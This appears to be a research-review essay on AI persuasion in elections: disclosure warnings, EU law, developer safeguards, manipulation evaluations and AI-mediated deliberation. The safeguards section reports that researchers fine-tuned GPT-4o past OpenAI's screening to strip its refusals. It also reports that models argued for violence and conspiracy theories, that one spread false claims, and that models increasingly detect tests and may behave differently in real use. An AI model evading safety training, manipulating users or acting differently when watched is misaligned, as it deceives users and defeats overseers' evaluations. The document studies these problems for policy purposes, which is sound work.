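Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner with a warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Those people trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but the banner did not reliably make them less sure of being right or more willing to repair the relationship. It also didn't change how understood they felt, and feeling understood may be how flattery influences people. People warned about an argument can look for its flaws, but they may see no reason to look for flaws in praise. A company could therefore add a warning that makes users feel protected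 while the flattery still affects them.

### What European law requires

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives an exception for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, along with the first duties to mark AI-made media. The notice should help people "calibrate their trust", according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

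The experiments give little reason to expect that a notice saying only that a message comes from an AI will make people harder to persuade, but it can still keep them from mistaking the AI for a person. A voter who answers a campaign text may think she is still texting a volunteer after an AI has taken over, and may stop replying once she learns it is an AI. The British experiment couldn't measure whether people would stop replying because everyone had to complete at least two rounds of chat.

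The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) on political advertising comes closer to revealing a motive. Since October 2025, according to the European Commission, political advertisements have had to carry a clear label and show who paid for them, what they cost and whether they were targeted at particular people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but recommend it as a model. The regulation's recitals define political advertising broadly, by purpose and context as well as by sponsor, so regulators might still apply it to some paid chatbot campaigns.

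Even then, the voter would learn who was paying but not what the chatbot was instructed to do. Naming the sponsor may also not be enough to stop the chatbot from persuading people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr framed every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and people who saw no notice still moved by 12.6 points. This evidence is uncertain because some participants may not have thought about the campaign until they answered questions afterwards.

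### Teaching people the techniques in advance

Inoculation shows people weak examples of manipulation so that they recognise stronger ones later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a more recent field experiment in which researchers showed 90-second videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users in advertising slots. The videos explained techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others.

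The evidence on inoculation is fairly encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies, with 7,286 people, lessons about emotional manipulation helped participants spot the technique, but helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. This makes sense because a truthful account of a war crime can be as emotional as an invented one.

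Most of this research used fixed material such as posts and videos. A chatbot can mix helpful and misleading replies in the same conversation, and the most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments relied on many factual claims. A lesson about emotional language would do little against them. People would need to learn to ask which facts are missing and to check the ones that matter.

General lessons about AI may not be enough either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Orchinik and Rand's warning was also a kind of literacy lesson, but it appeared just before the conversation and described the specific danger people were about to face.

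Lessons about AI persuasion are likely to protect people less as they forget them. By the end of the British survey, only 79% of those who had seen the full notice correctly recalled that it disclosed the chatbot's intent. The disclosure and warning experiments measured opinions soon after people read the message or finished the chat, so they provide little evidence about protection weeks later. Forgetting is a bigger problem for a school lesson, which has to last for years, than for a notice beside the chat, which has to work only for that conversation. To measure how quickly protection fades, researchers could teach people about AI persuasion and vary how many weeks pass before they talk to a persuasive chatbot.

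### Better judgement or just more doubt

A warning that makes people believe less of everything can leave them worse at telling truth from falsehood. Suppose a voter believes 80% of a chatbot's true claims and 40% of its false ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. If a warning halves both figures, to 40% and 20%, the gap shrinks to 20 points.

An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims in the 2026 British experiment as accurate, so the full notice mostly weakened persuasion based on true statements. Some loss of persuasive power was reasonable, since the chatbot presented only one side. But the experiment can't show whether the evidence justified a shift closer to 6.3 points or to 12.6.

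Orchinik and Rand found that general trust in AI held up, which is a good sign, but people could still trust AI in general while rejecting more of its correct answers. Orchinik and Rand left the effect on beneficial persuasion for later research. A useful experiment would randomize whether the chatbot argues for a true or false claim and whether people see a warning. A good warning would reduce belief in false claims much more than in true ones.

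Warnings may also affect people's actions and opinions to different degrees. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. In one experiment, instructing the AI to supply information was among the most effective ways to change attitudes but the least effective at getting people to act, for instance by signing a petition. A warning that halves the AI's effect on opinions might therefore reduce its effect on petition signing by much less, or much more.

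### Operators who won't disclose

A hostile operator has no reason to admit what its chatbot is trying to do. Honest campaigns also have a reason not to disclose it. In Britain, people who saw the full notice thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination could face the same reaction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit, which would help with operators that regulators can find. But voters might then assume that a chatbot without a notice is neutral, just as they might trust an unlabelled video.

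The general warning avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require the operator's cooperation. A phone maker, browser or election office could show it without knowing a chatbot's instructions. Since Orchinik and Rand found no detectable benefit from naming the chatbot's side, the general warning may be more practical.

However, the general warning is true of every chatbot, so people could see it hundreds of times and stop reading it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites *From Warning to Wallpaper*, research by Anderson and colleagues on how people get used to computer security warnings. Showing the warning only when a conversation turns to an election would make it rarer, but software would have to recognise those conversations, including ones where the chatbot raises the subject indirectly. A platform could test both versions on randomly chosen users for several months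 to see whether the fiftieth warning still works as well as the first.

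## Limiting manipulation in the AI system itself

A warning relies on the voter to notice it, remember it and argue back. The company that makes the chatbot could instead make it less likely to manipulate her. The company has more control over it than anyone else, but also profits when she keeps using the chatbot.

### Where a developer can act

A developer chooses which examples a model learns from and which answers earn a reward, and small changes to either can matter. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy. Some testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the other results looked good, and OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release.

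The developer can also write rules of conduct and train the model to follow them. It can train the model to refuse some requests or run a separate filter that blocks them. It can look for patterns across accounts that no single conversation reveals, such as 200 accounts used to make a chatbot pose as 200 different voters. And it can test a model before release and hold it back if the results are bad.

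Much of this depends on the company keeping the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on its own computers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

| Measure | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | The model keeps its habits until someone retrains it |
| Written rules | Rules learned in training last until someone retrains the model, but anyone can delete rules supplied as instructions |
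| Refusals | Learned refusals last until someone trains them away, and the company's filters no longer apply |
| Account monitoring | Nothing, because the company can't see who is using the model |
| Testing before release | The results describe the original model but not altered copies, and the company can't recall either |

Keeping a model's weights private gives only partial protection. OpenAI lets customers train their own versions of some models and screens the training data for harmful material. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) got past that screening and retrained GPT-4o. The original model refused to argue for acts such as torture and mass murder in 9 to 39% of cases, depending on the subject, while the retrained version refused in at most 2%.

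### Will the model argue for harmful things?

Separate tests are needed for whether a model will refuse to argue for something terrible, whether its arguments convince anyone if it complies, and whether it manipulates people when nobody asked it to.

Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether a model is willing to try to persuade someone, not whether it succeeds. It contains 600 statements, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. The model is told to persuade a user of one of them. A second AI plays the user, who initially disagrees, and a third judges whether each of the model's messages is an attempt to persuade. The third AI's verdicts matched the majority view of three human raters 84% of the time. Because no real person hears the arguments, the researchers could include topics that would be unethical to test on people.

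In 2025, GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with plainly harmful acts, but it tried to persuade the simulated user to commit 59 of those acts. Its safety training was apparently much better at preventing it from helping with crimes than from encouraging them.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026). The table shows how often each model argued for the plainly harmful acts.

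| Model | Attempts to persuade |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, set to reason a lot before answering | About 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, set to reason little | About 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model | 35% |

All three companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed. The differences between versions are more informative than the ranking. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the test, showed the companies its first results, and their next versions made far fewer attempts, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. Gemini 3 Pro then did worse than its predecessor. A safeguard in one version may be missing from the next, so developers have to repeat the test for every release.

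The safeguards were much weaker against ordinary falsehoods, which are more common in elections than calls for murder. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20% of the time when asked to argue for conspiracy theories. In a five-week course project, Begmuratov found that four models with public weights argued for them in 85 to 100% of cases.

### Does manipulation work on people?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side, while others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one version of the chat, the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to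 fear or false urgency. In the other, it was given no instructions to manipulate and was told not to deceive.

| Subject | Compared with reading cards | Manipulative version compared with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions moved more people | No detectable difference |
| Investment | Both versions moved more people | Strengthened existing views more often, but reversed no more of them |
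| Supplements | Only the manipulative version reversed more views, and the other strengthened fewer | Reversed more views |

The comparison with the cards mostly shows the effect of a conversation, which can persuade honestly. The last column is better evidence about manipulation, and it suggests the manipulative tactics added little on public policy. That fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many claims. It also means a count of such tactics can't predict how much a chatbot will influence people.

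An AI judge found at least one of eight tactics in 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies about policy and in 8.8% of the other version's. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If tactics appeared independently in each reply, at least one would appear within five replies in 84% of conversations with the manipulative version (1 − 0.697⁵) and 37% with the other (1 − 0.912⁵). But the tactics probably cluster in certain conversations.

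Some tactics may backfire. People who met appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, while those who met attacks on opponents were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have used appeals to fear when someone was already resisting. The eight tactics also leave out false statistics and missing context, which were a major way people were misled in other experiments.

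Results from one country may not hold in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States.

Google used an earlier round of this research to assess Gemini 3 Pro before release. It reported that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it succeeded more often. Kowal and colleagues object that the test was too small to show whether it did. On one measure, the odds that a participant's view would flip were more than twice as high as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margin of error was so wide that the difference could have been due to chance. They think the newer model probably is more effective, though the data support this only weakly.

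### Does it manipulate unasked?

The 8.8% figure comes closest to an answer, since nobody had told that version to use fear or guilt. But it still had a hidden goal, which an ordinary assistant shouldn't have. To see how a chatbot behaves without a hidden goal, testers can ask it the same question twice, changing only a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. Forethought calls this a "flip test" and proposes using it to check for bias towards the developer.

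Suppose a company called Alder makes an assistant and has a rival called Birch. Testers write 100 disputes in which a company's chatbot gave voters a wrong deadline and the company blamed the auditors who found the mistake. Each dispute has two versions, identical except for the company's name. The assistant sides with the auditors in 65 disputes when the company is Birch, but in only 40 when it is Alder. That is a gap of 25 percentage points, and a gap larger than about 14 points would rarely arise by chance.

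The testers should then swap Birch with another rival, Cedar. If that also produces a gap of 25 points, the assistant may simply respond differently to different companies. If the gap nearly disappears, favouritism towards Alder is more likely. A real test would need the companies' actual names, because a model can't favour a developer it has no information about.

The same method works for sycophancy. Testers could take 100 quarrels and describe each one to the assistant twice, with the same facts but a different party as the user. If the assistant says "you were right" in 140 of the 200 conversations, it must have said so to both sides in at least 40 quarrels. The testers can establish this without deciding who was right.

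An assistant can pass a flip test by being wrong in both versions, or by answering "it depends" every time. Forethought therefore suggests checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and penalising vague answers. It would also vary the tests periodically so that developers couldn't just train their models to pass. Forethought has published no scores with these proposals.

Any test before release can also mislead. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently with the voter.

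### What a trustworthy adviser would do

Avoiding manipulation isn't enough to make a chatbot a good adviser. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose three criteria:

- **Demonstrable competence.** The system should separate established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, keep up with new information and judge the reliability of its sources. Its developer should have to show this separately for each subject.
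- **Falsifiability.** It should show what its conclusion rests on and what would prove it wrong.
- **Epistemically virtuous behaviour.** It should avoid false statements, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its views when the evidence changes.

If the voter asks about the bribery video, such an adviser might say that it can't find the original recording and that the oldest copy appeared this morning. It could add that dated footage of the candidate in another city would count strongly against the video. She would then know what to look for and could catch any mistake the adviser made.

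Current systems can't fully meet the second criterion, because the reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be what produced it. Long explanations can also backfire. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people ignored complex explanations or trusted the system more just because it gave one.

### Company policies

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). King (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*.

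Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a model more closely when it may be approaching a threshold and prepares a response plan, which usually includes stronger safeguards. Google acknowledges that these assessments often involve subjective judgement. It may also accept a risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, because its release would add little to that risk. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasoned this way, the most careless developer would set the standard. The threshold also concerns misuse by other people, so it doesn't cover a model that flatters users because Google's training rewarded it.

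OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the dangers tracked by its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The revised framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which must also be measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

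Evidence that AI persuasion reaches few voters and that its effects fade gives OpenAI's decision some support. But investigations start only after a model is in use, and OpenAI's framework no longer sets a level of persuasive power that requires stronger safeguards.

Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its safety policy because it thought the capability was too poorly understood. It relies more on a "constitution", a document that describes how its Claude models should behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. But Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, still used false claims to promote conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues' instructions allowed it.

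### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For the main ban to apply, several things must be true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
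4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it has the same harm condition.

That condition keeps ordinary advertising out of the law's reach, but it makes the ban hard to apply to politics. If a chatbot's invented scandal changes a voter's mind, it is unclear what significant harm she has suffered. The harm to an election could be large, but a regulator would have to show that it was likely. Tests can't settle this directly, because researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measured milder outcomes for this reason.

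Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess their models for harmful manipulation before anyone has suffered harm. The code lists manipulation as one of four major risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and biological and other weapons. It describes manipulation mainly as attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks.

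American states have focused on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human, while California requires a notice if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is. In California, companies must also remind users they know are minors, every three hours, to take a break. People can sue under California's law.

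These rules may prevent some serious harm, but they do little to limit influence. Users of companion apps generally know they are talking to software, and in experiments, labeling a chatbot as AI didn't make it less persuasive. An early draft of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using an app, but legislators removed that part.

The best-known penalty for a companion chatbot came under data protection law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million, mainly because the company lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies to explain how they assess their companion chatbots' effects on children, but it did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

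### Telling good advice from manipulation

An appeal to fear or urgency isn't always manipulative. A doctor may be right to frighten a smoker by telling him he might not live to see his grandchildren. "Leave now, the river is rising" creates urgency, but it is manipulative only if the river isn't rising. A filter that removed every emotional appeal would also block good warnings.

A better test is whether the feeling fits the facts and whether the influence would last if the person knew how it worked. The smoker would probably not object to learning why his doctor mentioned his grandchildren. By contrast, the chatbot's effect in the British disclosure experiment halved when people read its instructions. The test is still imperfect, because people who learn of a motive may also reject sound arguments.

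Limiting manipulation is also harder when users don't want to be corrected. Someone curious about the flat-Earth theory, for example, may want it explained without a lecture. Marchal and colleagues point out that a full and friendly account could make the theory look respectable, while constant corrections could seem pedantic. They suggest refusing a small set of requests, such as those for content that incites violence, and otherwise adding context but leaving the choice to the user.

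### Who decides what a model will argue

Few people object when a model refuses to recruit for terrorists, but a developer that can train that refusal can also train a model to refuse one side of a tax debate. If a popular assistant wrote speeches for lower immigration but not for higher, only one side would have a free speechwriter. Users might never notice, because each would see only the answers to their own requests. A developer could also favor one side by accident, as when one line in X's instructions tilted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion.

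Outsiders could check for this with flip tests, which ask a model to argue for opposite sides of the same policy and compare how often it refuses and how well it writes for each side. Equal treatment isn't always right, because one factual claim can have much stronger evidence than another, so someone has to decide which disputes are open. The companies described here still write their own rules, but Marchal and colleagues argue that legitimate rules may need to come from a public process with experts, teachers and community representatives, not from developers alone.

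Models with public weights limit a developer's power over which arguments people can get help to make, because people who dislike the developer's choices can retrain the model or use another. Public weights also let a propagandist remove the model's refusals. A government that required every developer to keep its weights private would make manipulation harder for small operators, but it would also give a few companies more power over which arguments get help.

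## Helping divided groups understand one another

The candidate's supporters and opponents may still distrust one another even if investigators prove that the bribery video is fake and both sides accept this. His supporters may conclude that the other side made it and would do anything to win, while his opponents may feel sure that he takes bribes when nobody is filming.

People often misjudge their political opponents. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people thought members of the other party held more extreme and more uniform opinions than they did. People also overestimated how extreme and undemocratic members of the other party considered them. Removing false stories does little to correct these misperceptions, partly because most social media users seldom see such stories.

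### Changing what a feed shows

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared in Science, tested whether people feel warmer towards the other party when their feed shows fewer hostile political posts. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

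The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more to others'. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. The day after the experiment, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 2 degrees, so the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of growing hostility between American parties, but this comparison reflects how slowly such feelings change as much as how strongly the feed affects them. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people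 less angry and sad while they scrolled, but not in the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Earlier experiments had mostly changed whose posts people saw, with mixed results. Showing people more posts from the other side reduced polarisation in one experiment and increased it in another. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect from showing people less from like-minded sources.

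Stray and colleagues then ran a larger and longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their usual feeds or to one of five altered ones. The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, on an index that combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends in it.

| Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
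|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | No detectable effect |
| Move constructive posts up and hostile ones down | −0.042 |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | No detectable effect |
| Replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | No detectable effect |
| Add news from credible, politically varied outlets | −0.044 |
| All five combined | −0.027 |

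Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which is the most direct evidence here that a change to a feed can affect trust between people.

The altered feeds had no detectable effect on empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or estimates of how much the other party supported it. Participants therefore felt slightly better about their opponents but did not form a more accurate picture of them, at least on violence, and calibrated trust would require both.

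The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so there was roughly a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck (1 − 0.95^10, if the outcomes were independent). The similar result on X makes luck a less likely explanation for the drop in polarisation. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although dropout rates were similar across feeds. The extension worked only on computers, while most people read social media on their phones, so a platform that changed everyone's feed might get a larger effect. Politicians and journalists might also post differently if outrage no longer got them attention, but experiments on individual users can't test that.

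### What it would cost a platform

Platforms earn money from attention, so they have a reason to keep hostile posts that hold people's interest. In the six-month experiment, the altered feeds cut active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day (about 22 seconds) and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. Platforms may therefore lose little by altering their feeds, and X might even gain.

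Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. A platform that judged the added news by user satisfaction might drop it, even though it reduced polarisation about as much as anything else did.

Someone also has to decide which posts are hostile. A filter that demotes moral outrage could bury an accurate report of police brutality along with a slur. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it. To check whether a platform does this, outsiders would need to see which posts it demotes and whether it treats similar posts from each side alike.

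### How the Habermas Machine works

An AI can also mediate between people who have already agreed to discuss something. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system that writes a statement for a group to endorse. They call it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A group of about five people spends 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

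1. Opinions: each person privately writes a short paragraph with a view and the reasons for it.
2. Candidates: a language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. Predicted rankings: a second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election with those rankings.
4. Vote: the group sees several winning drafts from separate elections and ranks them for real.
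5. Critiques: each person privately writes what is wrong with the top statement.
6. Revision: the system drafts new statements that take account of the critiques, and the group votes again.

According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), each simulated election had 16 drafts, and the group voted on four winners. A draft wins if it would beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote. Suppose three of the five people favour lowering the voting age to 16 and two oppose it. The drafts are "lower the age", "keep it at 18" and "try it in local elections first". Both opponents prefer the trial to a full change. If one supporter has doubts and also prefers the trial, it beats "lower the age" by three votes to two. All three supporters prefer the trial to "keep it at 18", so it wins that vote three to two as well, and the compromise wins overall.

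### Did it bring people closer?

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six, where one member wrote statements for the other five. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. They also wrote only first statements, without critiques to work from. Independent raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative but no better at including the minority's view.

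Critiques helped. Groups preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time.

To see whether groups moved closer, the researchers subtracted the percentage of people on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups of five people. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Scores didn't rise when people only read one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have mattered. But groups also converged when they chose a human mediator's statement, so an AI may not be essential.

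The result held among 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who took part in three weekly online sessions. Their views moved in a common direction on five of nine subjects, but not on Brexit. None of this measured trust, and participants had little chance to learn what their opponents were like because they wrote privately to the system and never talked to one another.

Newer trials are less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money between charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement in either of two studies, although participants preferred having one. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested an AI that helped people think through their views before they met. The gap between the most extreme members narrowed by 0.56 points during the discussion,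 compared with 0.37 in the control groups. Individual opinions moved about as far overall with the AI as without it, so the AI may have changed when people reconsidered more than how much.

### Steering and hidden disagreement

A mediator that chooses the words can influence the result. One version of the charity facilitator reduced the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 percentage points, and the charities received real money based on the groups' decisions. Participants liked having a facilitator, so asking whether they approved of it would not have revealed the problem.

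Tessler and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in the Habermas Machine and found no detectable link between how often its statements favoured one side and how far a group moved toward it. But they measured which side a statement favoured, so they could have missed a statement that seemed balanced but left out one side's best argument. A stronger test would give the same opinions to several mediators built on different models and compare where the groups end up.

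Agreement can also conceal a minority's objections. In the voting-age example, if all three supporters had wanted the full change, "lower the age" would have won every vote by three to two. In practice, the system gave minorities more influence than that. They made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But opinions still drifted towards the majority overall, and an average could hide groups where the minority had little influence. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* therefore calls for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every group.

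Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that designers could strengthen minorities by changing how the system counts votes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a broader philosophical objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may take away people's freedom to reason for themselves. Publishing the remaining objections beside each statement would meet part of this concern, because readers could see what the group had not settled.

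### Polis and the Uber dispute in Taiwan

Polis is an online tool that maps the opinions of thousands of people. Participants submit short statements and vote on other people's. The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and groups people who vote alike. It then looks for statements that every group tends to support, which is a form of bridging-based ranking.

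Suppose a conversation has a group of 80 people and a group of 20. A simple way to score a statement is to multiply the two groups' approval rates.

| Statement | Large group | Small group | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.10 |
| B | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.53 |

Statement A has slightly more support overall, but B scores far higher.

Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to decide how to regulate Uber, as *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) recounts. Three ministries asked vTaiwan, a public consultation project, to handle the dispute. Voters on Polis first split into two opposing camps, but as more people took part, several statements won support from both. Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister, brought these statements to talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and new regulations followed.

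Polis showed the negotiators where the camps already agreed. Writing the regulations and settling the remaining disagreements still took negotiation and a government willing to act. *Conversation Networks* (2025) gives the meetings before and after the online vote as much credit as the vote itself. The earlier meetings produced good statements to vote on, and the later ones turned the statements the camps agreed on into proposals. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to tell from this case how much Polis contributed, or whether taxi drivers and Uber's supporters came to trust one another more.

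vTaiwan has since used Polis on dozens of issues, with more than 200,000 participants. Finding agreement is of little use if officials can't act on it, and Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation of this kind.

### Who takes part

Polis can find agreement only among the people who take part. One of its largest deployments, by the German political movement Aufstehen, had 33,547 participants, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026). People who join a movement's consultation are unlikely to represent Germany as a whole, and adding more volunteers from the same circles wouldn't correct this.

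Random selection helps. In 2022 Austria ran a national climate assembly over six weekends, along with five Polis conversations that more than 5,000 people joined. The online votes informed the assembly's work but didn't replace it.

Using AI to mediate a deliberation may discourage some people from taking part, and the mediator can't represent people who stay away. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, which found that participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

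### How long the gains last

The feed experiments don't show how long the benefit lasts after the feed returns to normal. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings one day after their experiment ended, while Stray and colleagues ran their final survey with the altered feeds still in place. The results from Stray and colleagues suggest that the benefit can last for months if a platform keeps the change. Researchers measured the Habermas Machine's effect on opinions only in surveys right after each session.

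Gains from conversation seem to fade quickly. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,983 Americans. Hostility fell when participants talked with someone from their own party who disagreed with them, or someone from the other party who agreed. Participants' policy views barely changed, so people can think better of their opponents without coming to agree with them. Most of the effects had disappeared a month later.

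There is less evidence about behaviour. The altered feeds changed how long people spent on each platform, but that doesn't show whether they treated anyone better. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, but left it to a companion study to examine whether these became less hostile. Researchers could also give participants money to share with a stranger from the other party, then repeat the test months later.

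It may be hard to get people to repeat conversations that reduce hostility. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment found these conversations less satisfying than the others.
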